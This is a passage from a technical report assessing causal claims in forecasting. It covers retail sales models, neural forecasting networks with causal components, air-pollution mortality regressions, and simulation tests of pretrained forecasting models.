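Wick and colleagues used the daily sales of 100 food products in 10 Walmart stores. They trained their models on data from 2013 to 2015 and tested them on 1 January to 22 May 2016, forecasting two days ahead. During the test period, a store sold an average of 3.28 units of each product a day.

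All the models used the store, the product, a linear trend, the day of the week, the time of year, a promotion flag and the ratio of the current price to the normal price. They also had features for the days around holidays, such as the week before Easter. Two models added exponentially weighted averages of past sales, one over all days and one over the same day of the week.

| Lagged sales as features | Residual correction | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
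|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1.65 | 10.09 |
| Yes | No | 1.69 | 10.84 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.68 | 10.41 |

The model without lagged sales has the lowest errors. Its absolute error is about 2% lower than the uncorrected model's, and its squared error is 7% lower. Compared with the corrected model, its absolute error is 2% lower and its squared error 3% lower. Wick and colleagues attribute the differences to temporal confounding.

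The table doesn't show how accurate the drivers are on their own, because it has no model without both lagged sales and correction. In the model with lagged sales, correction lowers the squared error by 0.43, more than the remaining gap of 0.32 to the best model. Correction probably matters even more without lagged sales. In one of the paper's examples, sales of a product change abruptly at the start of 2016. The driver-based forecasts are clearly wrong in the test period, but the correction soon brings the final forecasts back in line with actual sales. The best model therefore also depends on past sales, through the correction, so the test compares two ways of using them.

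The gap of 0.32 may also have explanations other than temporal confounding. The models with lagged sales had no features for earlier prices and promotions. In the model of the ice cream shop with unrecorded heat, using yesterday's sales without yesterday's discount caused the harm, and adding the discount removed that harm. A Walmart model with lagged sales and earlier prices and promotions might have done better than all three. Wick and colleagues also chose the smoothing parameters by what worked well in practice, and they used the same correction for both kinds of model, although the best setting may differ.

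The results include no estimate of uncertainty. The test contains up to 143,000 forecasts (1,000 combinations of product and store over 143 days), but a snowstorm or a late delivery affects many products at once, so a cautious analyst would treat each week as one observation. That leaves about 20, all from the same winter and spring. A difference of 2 or 3% could easily change sign in another period. The test also doesn't check the models' estimates of the effect of a price cut, because no one compared them with the results of setting prices independently of demand.

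The data come from the 2020 M5 forecasting competition, which covered 3,049 products in ten stores and asked for forecasts up to 28 days ahead. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes the leading entries. The winner averaged several sets of decision-tree models. Half of them forecast one day at a time, using each forecast as a past sales figure when forecasting the next day. The runner-up forecast product sales with tree models that used prices and the calendar but no past sales. The runner-up then scaled these forecasts to match totals for whole stores and other large groups, which a neural network had forecast from past sales alone.

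The runner-up's method is close to the two-step procedure of Wick and colleagues, and its error score of 0.528 was close to the winner's 0.520. The entries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show how much past sales help. But the result suggests that a forecaster can leave past sales out of the main model with little loss of accuracy if a second step adds them back.

### Neural networks with causal components

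Several recent neural networks for forecasting have components that their designers call causal. *DAG* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that transfers patterns learned from the drivers to the target. *CAIFormer* (Zhang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) selects inputs with a causal graph inferred from the data. *Caformer* (Zhang, Zou and Tang, 2024) and *Deciphering Spatio-Temporal Graph Forecasting* (Xia, Liang and colleagues, 2023) present networks based on backdoor adjustment, the latter called CaST. The last column of the table gives each network's error relative to its best competitor's.

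| Network | Source of false associations | Remedy | Error relative to best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | Not specified | Reuses attention weights learned from the drivers | About 10% lower on average over eight datasets |
| CAIFormer | Series with no direct link to the target in the graph | Masks them | 0.2 to 7% lower on six datasets |
| Caformer | An unobserved "environment" | Infers it from the series and applies a version of the adjustment formula | 2 to 7% lower on eight datasets, 15% higher on road traffic |
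| CaST | An unobserved environment and misleading neighbouring sensors | Backdoor adjustment for the first, front-door adjustment for the second | 0.6 to 4% lower on three datasets |

The errors are mean squared errors except for CaST, where they are mean absolute errors. Most of the gains are small, and a new network differs from its competitors in many ways, so an ablation is better evidence of what the causal component contributes. In an ablation, researchers remove one component and measure the error again.

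### The target's own history and future drivers

The ablation of DAG also tests leaving out past values. Qiu and colleagues trained versions of their network with only the target's history, only the drivers' future values, or both. The forecasts reach 720 steps ahead for Electricity and 360 for the other datasets. PJM and DE contain electricity prices from the eastern United States and Germany, respectively.

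| Mean squared error | Electricity | PJM | DE | Energy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 0.512 | 0.191 | 0.846 | 0.263 | 0.453 |
| Future drivers | 0.488 | 0.169 | 0.483 | 0.637 | 0.444 |
| Both | 0.313 | 0.131 | 0.480 | 0.169 | 0.273 |
| Both, with causal modules | 0.246 | 0.130 | 0.462 | 0.169 | 0.252 |

Leaving out the target's history raises the error only from 0.480 to 0.483 for German prices, but nearly quadruples it in the Energy dataset. On average, the target's history and the other features forecast about equally well alone and much better together.

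This comparison favours the drivers because the network receives their future values. In some datasets these are known approximately in advance, but in Electricity the "drivers" are the other series in the dataset, and no forecaster would know their future. When Qiu and colleagues made the network predict the drivers itself, its error for German prices, averaged over two forecast horizons, was 0.603 instead of 0.370.

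The causal modules improve the forecasts less than the choice of inputs does. One module learns to predict the drivers' future from their past. The network then reuses that module's attention weights over past periods to forecast the target from its own past. The other module learns to predict past values of the target from past drivers, then applies the same weights to future drivers. Reusing weights can help if the drivers and the target change in similar ways over time, or if the relation between them is stable. Both conditions can hold even if the drivers do not influence the target, and the method does not adjust for confounders.

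Nearly four fifths of the modules' average gain comes from Electricity, the dataset with the unrealistic drivers, and the modules bring no gain on Energy. The extra prediction tasks may help the network whether or not the associations are causal. Qiu and colleagues could have tested this by training a version that transfers weights from an unrelated series.

### Choosing inputs with an inferred graph

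CAIFormer begins with the PC algorithm, a causal discovery method that removes the edge between two variables if they are independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. For each target, the network uses the target's own history, its direct causes and effects, and the rest of its Markov blanket, so the aim is to find a good set of predictors. Zhang, Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not account for hidden confounders.

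The graph has one point per variable and no time lags, so the blanket may be the wrong set of variables for forecasting. In the cruise ship example, yesterday's coffee sales at the harbour café help to predict today's ice cream sales. But if ships dock on unrelated days, coffee and ice cream sales on the same day are independent. A graph without lags would have no edge between them, and the network would treat the café's sales as irrelevant.

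The ablation gives the following mean squared errors, averaged over four forecast horizons. ETTh1 contains hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, and Exchange contains daily exchange rates.

| Inputs | Weather | ETTh1 | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 0.259 | 0.469 | 0.367 |
| Direct causes and effects | 0.282 | 0.491 | 0.415 |
| The same, with 10% of the mask shuffled | 0.331 | 0.512 | 0.439 |
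| All three groups of inputs | 0.239 | 0.439 | 0.345 |

A target's own history is the best single group of inputs in all three datasets. Adding the other two groups reduces the error by 6 to 8%. Shuffling a tenth of the mask that determines which series the network may use makes the forecasts worse. This is some evidence that the graph selects useful series, but it doesn't show that the graph's arrows are causal, since a list of the most strongly correlated series might be just as useful. Zhang, Qiang and colleagues tested shuffling only in versions without the target's own history, where the other series matter most.

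The mask may not completely exclude the other series. In the paper's formula, the network multiplies their attention scores by zero before the softmax function turns the scores into weights. Softmax gives a score of zero a positive weight, so information from these series could still reach the forecast. To exclude them, the network would have to set their scores to minus infinity.

A more serious problem is that Zhang, Qiang and colleagues used the test data to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the final version of the trained network, so the reported error is likely to be lower than the error on new data. CAIFormer beats its best competitor by less than 3% on five of the six datasets, and using the test data this way might be enough to explain that advantage.

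### Backdoor adjustment inside a network

Caformer and CaST treat an unobserved "environment" as the confounder. In traffic data, this could be weather and public events. Both networks infer the environment from the series they are forecasting. CaST sorts it into a small set of learned types (10 for air pollution in Beijing, for example) and uses a mixture of them at test time.

The papers justify this with the adjustment formula, which weights each environment by its overall frequency. The networks instead derive the environment or its weights from the current input, so a recent cold spell gives more weight to cold environments, much as it would in an ordinary conditional forecast.

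For forecasting, the conditional weights are better. Suppose the shop in the invented 100-day records forecasts sales from the price alone because nobody recorded the holidays. The mean squared error is 448 if it uses the conditional averages of 184 and 104 tubs, and 1,024 if it uses the adjusted averages of 136 and 116, ignoring variation among days of the same type and price. The adjusted averages would also do worse in a backtest, because the backtest covers a period with the old pricing habits.

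A gain in such a backtest can't come from correct backdoor adjustment, because the conditional average has the lowest expected squared error while conditions stay the same. As with the substitute confounder of Gao and colleagues, the gain may come from easier training or better use of the past data.

It is also unclear which intervention the formulas describe. Caformer's formula sets the "cross-time dependency", a pattern that the network calculates, while CaST's sets the past readings of traffic or pollution sensors. A forecaster doesn't need to know the effect of those readings, just as the shop doesn't need to know the effect of yesterday's sales on today's.

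The front-door adjustment in CaST requires an intermediate step through which past readings affect future ones. For this step, Xia and colleagues use a representation that the network calculates from the past readings and the links between sensors. But traffic doesn't pass through this representation on its way from one junction to the next, so the representation cannot be that step.

Removing Caformer's environment module, which is meant to remove confounding, raises its squared error by an average of 6% over nine datasets. Removing the other two main modules one at a time raises it by 7% and 5%, so the environment module is about as useful as the others. Zhang, Zou and Tang do not replace it with a module of the same size that has no causal interpretation, so they cannot tell whether the reasoning about confounding matters. A later version of the work, *Caformer* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues,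 2025), reports squared errors on road traffic up to 26.2% lower than those of the network PatchTST. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of competitor. In the 2024 version, Caformer's average error on traffic was 11% lower than PatchTST's but 15% higher than that of another network, iTransformer.

In CaST, removing the environment features increases the error only slightly, while removing the remaining features of the series increases it a lot. Still, the environments seem to contain real information. In the Beijing data, one environment type was much more common in the test months (November and December) than in the training months (January to August). It was associated with low temperature and high air pressure, although the network had no weather data. This environment type is therefore a useful stand-in for the season, as a calendar feature might be.

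Xia and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of the part of CaST that models links between sensors. They replaced it with two other methods for the same task, and the mean absolute error in Beijing rose from 22.90 to 23.77 with one and 24.28 with the other. Their design is more accurate than these alternatives, but the claim that the links are causal depends on an example. During a south wind in November 2019, the estimated influence of one station on another to the south of it increased, which they attribute to the wind carrying pollution southward. A south wind blows from the south, so it should have carried pollution north. The explanation works if they meant a wind blowing towards the south, but an example that depends on this reading is weak evidence.

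Xia and colleagues trained each network five times. For Beijing, CaST's mean absolute error was 22.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 23.43 and 0.29 for the best competitor. These standard deviations measure only the randomness of training, not how much the difference would vary from one winter to another.

### Do causal features work better in new settings?

Many advocates of causal features expect the advantage to appear only when conditions change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. Each dataset covered several settings, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For every task, they compared a model that used all available features with one that used only those with a causal influence on the outcome.

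The model with all features was more accurate than the one with only causal features in every task, in the original setting and in the new one. The model with only causal features also lost at least as much accuracy between settings. Methods designed to learn stable causal relations performed about as well as ordinary models trained on the selected causal features.

This result is consistent with the theory that the relation between a target and its direct causes is more stable, because a model's errors can be stable and still be larger than another model's. In the model of the shop with unrecorded heat, adding yesterday's sales made the equation less stable, but it remained more accurate than the equation without them, even after the shop began to set discounts at random.

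A larger shift can reverse the ranking. If the manager stops calling in extra cashiers for promotions, the mean squared error of the model that uses promotions and cashiers rises from 0 to 450, while the error of the model that uses only promotions stays at 225.

Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that the first case is more typical. Their evidence is limited for forecasters because it does not come from time series and because most real datasets lack some of the outcome's causes. A model restricted to known causes therefore loses the information that other features carry about the missing ones. The papers on the four neural networks do not fill the gap, because they do not identify a policy shift in their test data and so cannot show whether the causal components would help after one.

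### What a backtest can establish

A backtest estimates the error of a complete forecasting procedure, including its features, corrections and retraining. The estimate is a good guide to future errors if the forecaster chose all settings without looking at the test data, used only information available at the time, and has reason to expect similar conditions. A retailer deciding whether to drop lagged sales could compare models with different combinations of lagged sales, residual correction, and earlier prices and promotions. Repeating the comparison over several test periods would show whether a gain of 2 or 3% is reliable enough to affect its orders.

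Such a test can justify choosing a forecasting method even if it doesn't show what a price cut would do. For example, it could not distinguish the market-square shop from the station shop, however long it ran, if pricing habits stayed the same.

A backtest can provide evidence about the price effect if the shop changes how it sets prices during the test period. A model with the wrong effect may then become less accurate, as the forecast for the market-square shop would if discounts became random. The evidence is strongest if nothing else changes at the same time. If a competitor opens nearby that week, the forecasts may fail even though the estimated price effect is correct.

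## Observational studies: air pollution, deaths and unmeasured seasonal causes

Researchers can't randomize a city's air pollution, so they use daily records to study whether it kills people within days. These records include deaths, pollution and weather, but usually not influenza, which raises deaths in winter and can coincide with seasonal pollution. Influenza can therefore confound the estimate, like the unrecorded events in the shop example. The effect of pollution is also small, with estimates for American cities of around 0.2% more deaths for every extra 10 µg/m³ of PM10 (particles less than 10 micrometres across). In a city with 50 deaths a day, a 10 µg/m³ increase would mean one extra death every ten days.

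### The standard regression

Peng, Dominici and Louis (2006), in *Model choice in time series studies of air pollution and mortality*, describe the usual model. In this report's notation it is

log E[Y(t)] = β₀ + βX(t) + f(t) + q(Z(t)) + day of the week,

where Y(t) is the number of deaths, X(t) is pollution on the same day or shortly before, and q is a curve for temperature Z(t). If β is 0.0002, an extra 10 µg/m³ raises expected deaths by 0.2%.

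The smooth function of time, f(t), stands in for slowly changing causes that nobody measured, such as the influenza season, better medical care and population growth. Because these causes barely change between neighbouring days, the regression in effect compares polluted days with cleaner ones in the same few weeks, at similar temperatures. The function does not adjust for confounders that come and go within a few days. It is also of little use for forecasting, because analysts fit it to the deaths before and after each day and have no reliable way to extend it into next month.

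Analysts usually build f(t) from splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. They measure its flexibility in degrees of freedom, roughly the number of separate adjustments the curve can make. With seven a year, the curve can follow changes that take about two months. *A constrained iteratively reweighted least squares framework for generalised linear models* (2025) uses seven a year together with the day of the week, and calls this specification typical of the field.

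### How flexible should the trend be?

In an invented city with 50 deaths a day, pollution has no effect on deaths. A hidden cause rises and falls every three months, moving deaths by up to 1% and pollution by up to 5 µg/m³ in each direction. Other influences on pollution change independently from day to day and have a variance of 100.

If the trend is not flexible enough to follow the hidden cause, the regression attributes the shared wave to pollution. The false coefficient is the covariance of the two waves divided by the variance of pollution, 0.025/112.5 = 0.00022. That is 0.22% more deaths per 10 µg/m³, similar to estimates for real cities. Using a trend that can follow the wave removes the bias, which may take perhaps 12 degrees of freedom a year instead of 4.

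Making the trend even more flexible makes the estimate less precise. It can also hide a real effect spread over several weeks, because the trend absorbs the slow part of the response. The epidemiologist Joel Schwartz showed this in a comment published with Peng and colleagues' paper. He used real PM10 data from Chicago to simulate deaths with an effect that lasted 45 days. Trends with five to seven degrees of freedom a year gave unbiased estimates of the total effect, and more flexible ones underestimated it.

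In the invented city, choosing the trend's flexibility by how well it predicts deaths would leave the confounding in place. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) makes the choice this way, scoring the model's fit with a penalty of two points for each degree of freedom. Going from 4 to 12 degrees of freedom a year over eight years adds 64 in total, which brings a penalty of 128 points and improves the fit by about 64 points by fitting noise. For the AIC to choose the more flexible trend, following the wave would have to improve the fit by at least another 64 points. It improves it by only about 7, because deaths vary by chance by about 7 a day and the wave changes them by at most half a death.

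If the analyst instead looks for the trend that best predicts pollution, following the wave improves the criterion by about 340 points, so the analyst picks the flexible trend. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved semiparametric time series models of air pollution and mortality*, gave this approach a theoretical basis. With one common type of spline, a trend flexible enough to represent the smooth part of pollution gives an unbiased estimate of β, at least in large samples. The analyst does not need to model every cause of death, because removing the smooth part of pollution blocks the backdoor paths through smooth causes.

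### Predicting deaths or predicting pollution

Peng and colleagues compared the criteria in simulations based on deaths, temperature and PM10 in Minneapolis–St Paul from 1987 to 1994. They fitted smooth trends to these data and used them to generate hundreds of artificial series in which pollution had no effect on deaths. The pollution trend was more flexible than the trend in deaths in some scenarios (seven degrees of freedom a year against four) and less flexible in others. They also varied how closely pollution followed its trend. The table gives the average false increase in deaths per 10 µg/m³ when pollution had the more flexible trend.

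| Criterion for the trend | Natural splines, loose link | Natural splines, close link | Penalised splines, loose link | Penalised splines, close link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of pollution | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.04% | −0.03% |
| Best prediction of deaths (AIC) | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.15% | 1.01% |
| The same with a larger penalty (BIC) | 0.47% | 2.82% | 0.65% | 2.93% |
| Least autocorrelation in the residuals | 0.31% | 1.72% | 0.57% | 2.71% |

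Penalised splines start with many pieces and then shrink their coefficients, so they need more degrees of freedom to remove the same confounding. Choosing the trend that best predicted pollution worked well with both types of spline. Choosing it by AIC worked nearly as well, except when penalised splines were combined with a close link. In that case the bias was five times the effect estimated in real cities.

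For a single city, a bias of 0.12% matters little next to a standard error of about 0.8%. The statistician Nancy Reid, also commenting on the paper, pointed out that bias matters much more when researchers combine cities, since averaging reduces random error but not a bias that the cities share. The simulations could not show a flexible trend hiding a real effect, because they included no real effect. They also left out unmeasured confounders that change from day to day.

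The choice of criterion made less difference in real data from 100 American cities for 1987 to 2000. With natural splines, the estimated increase in deaths was 0.20% whether the trend was chosen to best predict deaths or pollution. With penalised splines, the estimates were 0.25% and 0.26%, respectively. Minimising the autocorrelation of the residuals gave higher estimates, 0.25% with natural splines and 0.35% with penalised splines. All the estimates had 95% intervals above zero.

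When Peng and colleagues instead gave every city the same number of degrees of freedom, the natural-spline estimate settled at about 0.15%, but only with at least nine per year. If the estimate falls as the trend becomes more flexible, the trend may be removing confounding. But Schwartz suggested that it was removing delayed effects of pollution on neighbouring days, which the model had attributed to a single day. Most of the cities measured PM10 only every sixth day, so Peng and colleagues could not easily test this by including several days' pollution in the model.

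Schwartz also argued that confounders that vary over a few days are unlikely. Once the model includes weather and the day of the week, pollution varies on that timescale mainly because of the height at which air mixes and the route by which it arrived. People in Philadelphia do not change their diet when their air comes from Ohio instead of Ontario. For influenza, he cited research that used pneumonia admissions to identify epidemics and found that fitting a separate curve to each one did not change the PM10 coefficient. Such evidence is more informative about a specific confounder than any score for the model's fit.

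Santos Filho, Câmara and Aguilar (2025), in *Association between Air Pollutants and Hospitalizations for Cardiovascular Diseases*, repeated the comparison of criteria for heart disease and stroke admissions in São Paulo from 2010 to 2019. The trend that best predicted admissions had about 3 degrees of freedom a year, while the trends that best predicted the pollutants had 11 to 14. The estimates are for a 10 µg/m³ increase in pollutant concentration.

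| Pollutant | Trend chosen to predict admissions | Trend chosen to predict the pollutant |
|---|---|---|
| PM10 | 1.20% | 1.08% |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1.33% | 1.47% |
| Sulphur dioxide | 14.31% | 7.66% |

The true effects are unknown, so Santos Filho and colleagues rely on the earlier theory when they judge the right-hand column less biased. The gap for sulphur dioxide looks large partly because 10 µg/m³ is almost four times the city's average concentration. For a typical fluctuation of about 2 µg/m³, the estimates are 2.9% and 1.6%. The regression they print also has no term for the day of the week, and its trend is not flexible enough to remove a weekly cycle in traffic and admissions.

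Some studies avoid fitting a trend. *Short-Term Relationship Between Air Pollution and Mortality from Respiratory and Cardiovascular Diseases* (2025) uses a time-stratified case-crossover design, which compares the day of each death with other days in the same short period, such as the same month. This controls for causes that stay constant within the period, so choosing the period's length raises the same problem as choosing how flexible a trend should be.

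Long-term trends still distort estimates in recent studies. In Toronto, pollution levels changed so much over the years that high and low days tended to come from different periods. *A Unified Framework for Multiple Exposure Distributed Lag Non-Linear Models* (2026) finds that comparing high and low pollution levels from all years combined makes pollution appear to reduce deaths. With levels taken from 2001, the estimated effects on deaths are positive but very uncertain. Similarly, in yearly data on whole countries, conventional models link more fine-particle pollution to longer lives. *Paradoxical PM2.5-longevity estimates in global country panels* (2026) reports that giving each economy its own trend changes the estimate to −0.02 years of life per 10 µg/m³, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.13. This removes the apparent benefit but is not evidence of harm.

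### Testing with tomorrow's pollution

Tomorrow's pollution cannot cause today's illness. If it still predicts today's illness after the model has accounted for today's pollution, weather and season, then something is wrong with the model. Flanders, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *A Method for Detection of Residual Confounding*, turned this idea into a test. Suppose an unmeasured weather pattern U lasts several days and influences both pollution and health:

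X(t) ← U → Y(t) and U → X(t+1).

The analyst adds X(t+1) to the regression and divides its coefficient by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is a warning. In the shop model with unrecorded events, tomorrow's discount would get a coefficient of 0.24 even though it has no effect on today's sales.

The test assumes that today's illness does not influence tomorrow's pollution. This would be false if officials restricted traffic after a rise in emergency visits. The test can also give a false alarm if a hidden cause of illness influences tomorrow's weather, and through it tomorrow's pollution, without confounding today's pollution. Adding tomorrow's weather to the model closes that path, but in the simulations it often made real confounding harder to detect. Measurement error or a response curve with the wrong shape can also trigger the test.

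Flanders and colleagues based their simulations on ten years of data on ozone and emergency visits for asthma in Atlanta. They generated visits from a known model in which ozone had no effect, then left variables out of the analysis. The false effects in the table are for an ozone increase of 25 parts per billion.

| Left out of the analysis | False effect of ozone | Share of simulations with a warning |
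|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 5% |
| Day of the week | 0.7% | 77% |
| Trend within the season | −0.8% | 44% |
| Trend within the season and month | −4.3% | 100% |
| Maximum temperature | 1.1% | 14% |
| Maximum and minimum temperature | 1.3% | 24% |

Flanders and colleagues say that the test tended to be weakest where there was little confounding. Yet leaving out both temperatures caused almost twice as much bias as leaving out the day of the week, and the test detected the missing temperatures less than a third as often. When ozone had a true effect of 2.6%, the detection rate for the missing temperatures fell to 10%, not far above the false alarm rate. For carbon monoxide and cardiovascular emergencies, the test sometimes had almost no ability to detect confounding.

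The test can miss even a large bias. Suppose a hidden confounder causes half the variation in pollution, harmless influences cause the other half, and both fade at the same rate. Tomorrow's pollution then adds no information about which of them raised pollution today, so its coefficient is zero, however much data the analyst has. The test also misses a confounder that lasts only one day, because it is unrelated to tomorrow's pollution.

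A warning is therefore more informative than the absence of one. *Exposure to daily mean and maximum 1-hour PM2.5 concentrations*, a 2025 study of child deaths in Mexico City, adds the next day's pollution to its model. It treats no association between next-day pollution and deaths, together with little change in the main estimate, as a sign of limited confounding. That interpretation needs support from simulations showing that the test would have detected the confounders that matter in Mexico City.

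Adding tomorrow's pollution to the model can also reduce the bias, as Flanders, Strickland and Klein (2015) propose in *A New Method for Partial Correction of Residual Confounding*. In the shop model with unrecorded events, adding tomorrow's discount lowers the estimated effect from 1.50 to 1.40, closer to the true effect of 1. Simulations in *Using Negative Exposures to Partially Control for Unmeasured Confounders*, a 2023 thesis from Emory University, show that this method can reduce the bias but is not guaranteed to.

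A full correction needs a second proxy. Cui, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1 Mobile Device Data*, combine future treatments with past outcomes to estimate effects for one person at a time. They applied the method to smartphone data from people with bipolar disorder. An earlier analysis had found that text messaging affected one participant's negative mood, and the correction weakened this estimated effect. The correction would be invalid if a bad mood yesterday directly made someone text less today.

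### Past deaths and autocorrelated residuals

The standard regression leaves out lagged deaths because one day's deaths from heart disease do not cause the next day's. With infectious diseases, today's patients infect tomorrow's, so *Housefly Population Density Correlates with Shigellosis among Children in Mirzapur, Bangladesh* (2013) uses a transitional model, which includes past case counts among the predictors. In *The effect of temperature, humidity, precipitation and cloud coverage*, a 2022 study of COVID-19 and weather, adding the previous day's cases removed more autocorrelation from the residuals than adding the previous day's residual. Removing autocorrelation does not make the estimated effect of weather more accurate, because past counts can open a path between the driver and a hidden cause, as in the shop example with unrecorded heat.

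For other illnesses, researchers mostly check the residuals after fitting the trend. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a 2016 tutorial, states that autocorrelation is rarely a problem once the model accounts for season, and recommends adjusting for any that remains. Some studies also use the residuals to choose the trend. In *Fine Particulate Matter Constituents and Cardiopulmonary Mortality*, a 2012 study of a Chinese city, the researchers increased the trend's flexibility until the residual autocorrelation over 30 days reached a minimum. This is close to the criterion that gave false effects of up to 2.71% in Peng and colleagues' simulations.

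Residuals without autocorrelation do not rule out confounding, because checking for autocorrelation does not test whether the missing causes are related to pollution. In the shop with unrecorded heat, the regression on discounts alone had autocorrelated errors but estimated the effect correctly. At the market-square shop, the errors had no autocorrelation, but the estimate was 50% too high. Peng and colleagues conclude that some negative autocorrelation in the residuals may be necessary, since a trend flexible enough to remove the confounding often produces it.

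Autocorrelation can make the standard error of an estimate too small or too large. Peng and colleagues argue that this hardly affects an average over many cities. Schwartz replied that a software error that distorted standard errors had also hardly affected such averages, yet researchers had reanalysed hundreds of studies because of it. Some analysts also have far fewer than 100 cities to average.

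*Ambient air pollution and meteorological factors*, a 2026 study of hand, foot and mouth disease in Shenzhen, checks for autocorrelation separately from choosing the model. The researchers test the residuals for autocorrelation, refit each model with the previous day's residual as an extra variable, and compare 60 pairs of estimates. This comparison can show whether short-term autocorrelation affects the results, but an unmeasured cause of both pollution and infection could bias both estimates in a pair equally.

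## Simulations and laboratory systems: forecasts tested against known effects

Simulations let researchers check which method of adjustment comes closest to the true effect, which they can't do for something like the effect of a day's air pollution on deaths, where the true effect is unknown. The researcher writes the equations, runs them twice with the same random shocks but different values of the driver, and takes the difference between the runs as the exact effect. In 2026 several groups used this approach to test pretrained forecasting models, which forecast a new series without further training. Some of these models accept planned future values of a driver. For example, a shop can enter its past sales and discounts along with next week's planned discounts, then change the plan and read the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the change.

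One such model is Amazon's Chronos-2. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chronos-2* that it infers how the series are related from the history it receives with each request. They trained this ability on simulated data, some of it generated from randomly drawn causal graphs. But Thumm, Anthony and Chen (2026) note in *DoTime* that training data of this kind contain no interventions.

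### The confounding gap

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested Chronos-2 and three other models, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5, on simulated series that follow

Z(t) = 0.6Z(t−1) + noise
X(t) = 0.5X(t−1) + αZ(t−1) + noise
Y(t) = 0.5Y(t−1) + βX(t) + γZ(t−1) + noise,

where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. At the ice cream shop, Z would be local events, X the discount and Y sales. One more unit of discount raises sales on the same day by β, which is 1 in most of the tests. Events influence discounts with strength α and sales with strength γ, and Bai varied both between 0 and 1.5. If α is zero, discounts are unrelated to events, as in a randomised experiment.

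In the main test, each model received 512 days of history and forecast the next 64 days twice, once with the planned discounts and once with all of them raised by one standard deviation. The estimated effect is the difference between the two forecasts for the first day, divided by the size of the increase. The confounding gap is then

average estimate after confounded history − average estimate after randomised history.

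Since β is the same in both cases, a model that estimates the effect correctly has a gap of zero. But a model that ignores the driver, such as TimesFM-2.5 without its add-on for drivers, also has a gap of zero. Bai therefore also compares the estimate after randomised history with β.

Least squares is the baseline. Suppose α, β and γ are all 1 and nobody recorded the events. A regression of sales on today's discount and yesterday's sales gives an effect of 1.51 after confounded history and 0.88 after randomised history, a gap of 0.63. The second estimate is too low because yesterday's sales are a collider between earlier discounts and the hidden cause, as in the model with unrecorded heat.

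### Why associations are the default

Forecasting models are trained to minimize error on series as they were observed. Under squared error, the best possible forecast is E[Y | history, X = x]. Bai writes the difference between the forecasts for two values of X as the effect of changing X plus a confounding term, which disappears if the variables the model conditions on block every backdoor path. This argument applies to any model architecture. If a path is open, a more accurate model gets closer to the association between X and Y, but not necessarily to the effect of X.

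Recording the confounder up to today doesn't close every path when a plan covers several days. Let α, β and γ be 1 again, and suppose the shop raises its discounts by one unit tomorrow and the day after. The true effect on the second day's sales is 1.5, of which 0.5 carries over from the first day. The forecaster has to estimate tomorrow's events, and because unusually large discounts followed events in the history, the larger discount planned for the second day raises that estimate. This adds 0.25 to the forecast and makes the effect look like 1.75, even though the shop's discounts don't cause events. If the forecaster also receives the confounder's future values, for example from the town's event calendar, it doesn't have to estimate them and the path is closed.

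In these equations, sales on the first planned day depend on the last recorded value of the confounder Z, so there is no need to guess it. Bai's least-squares yardstick still estimates this value from the discount, which makes it too lenient when the confounder's past is available. A forecaster that made full use of the record would have no gap on the first day.

### Results for the four models

The second column of the table shows how the models' gaps compare with those of least squares when the confounder is hidden.

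| Method | Gap relative to least squares | Estimated effect when the true effect is 0 | Share of the gap left when the confounder's future is supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 0.44 | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 with its add-on | 1.26 | 0.72 | 88% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 107% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 0.47 | 58% |

The third column shows the false effects the models gave when their history was confounded and included the confounder's past values. TabPFN-TS cannot use a variable with only past values, so it also received the confounder's future values. When the history was randomised, all four models correctly gave an effect of almost exactly zero.

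Adding the confounder's past made little difference. Chronos-2's average gap was 0.77 without it and 0.73 with it, and TiRex-2's was 0.62 either way. Longer histories did not help either. With 2,048 days and a hidden confounder, Chronos-2 still had a gap of 0.98 in the settings tested.

Bai suggests that three of the models behave like a regression that leaves out yesterday's sales. In the example with all coefficients equal to 1, such a regression gives an effect of 2.32 after confounded history and 1.33 after randomised history, because its estimate for today's discount includes the lasting influence of earlier discounts and events. The gap between the two, 0.99, is much larger than the gap of 0.63 for the regression that includes yesterday's sales. Bai's suggestion fits the gaps of all three models well, but it fits the estimates only for TimesFM-2.5, whose add-on is a regression of this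 kind. After randomised history, TimesFM-2.5 gave an effect of 1.32. Chronos-2 gave 0.84 and TiRex-2 gave 0.95, which are too low, while the regression's estimate is too high.

When given the confounder's future values, Chronos-2 adjusted for only part of the confounding, and TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 hardly adjusted at all. TiRex-2 responded less to the driver when the confounder was included, and its estimate after randomised history fell from 0.97 to 0.63.

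A further test separates these failures from cases where the data cannot determine the effect. Bai built pairs of systems whose drivers and targets have the same joint distribution but whose effects differ, like the market-square and station shops. If the confounder is hidden, no method can tell the two systems apart, and least squares gave the same effect for both. When the confounder's future values were supplied, least squares recovered 100% of the difference between the effects, so the data contained enough information. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 did not use all of it and recovered 75% and 34% of the difference.

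Bai also found much of this information inside the models, using linear probes, which are simple regressions on a network's internal values. For Chronos-2, the probes distinguished confounded from randomised histories 96% of the time and explained 71% of the variation in the true effect when the history was confounded. For TiRex-2, the figures were 94% and 86%. These results show that the models retain information about the effect, but not that they compute it, because the histories included the confounder and ordinary regression statistics from the same histories predict the effect almost perfectly. The probes were also trained on examples labelled with the true effect, which a forecasting model never receives.

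### Forecast accuracy and the direction of an effect

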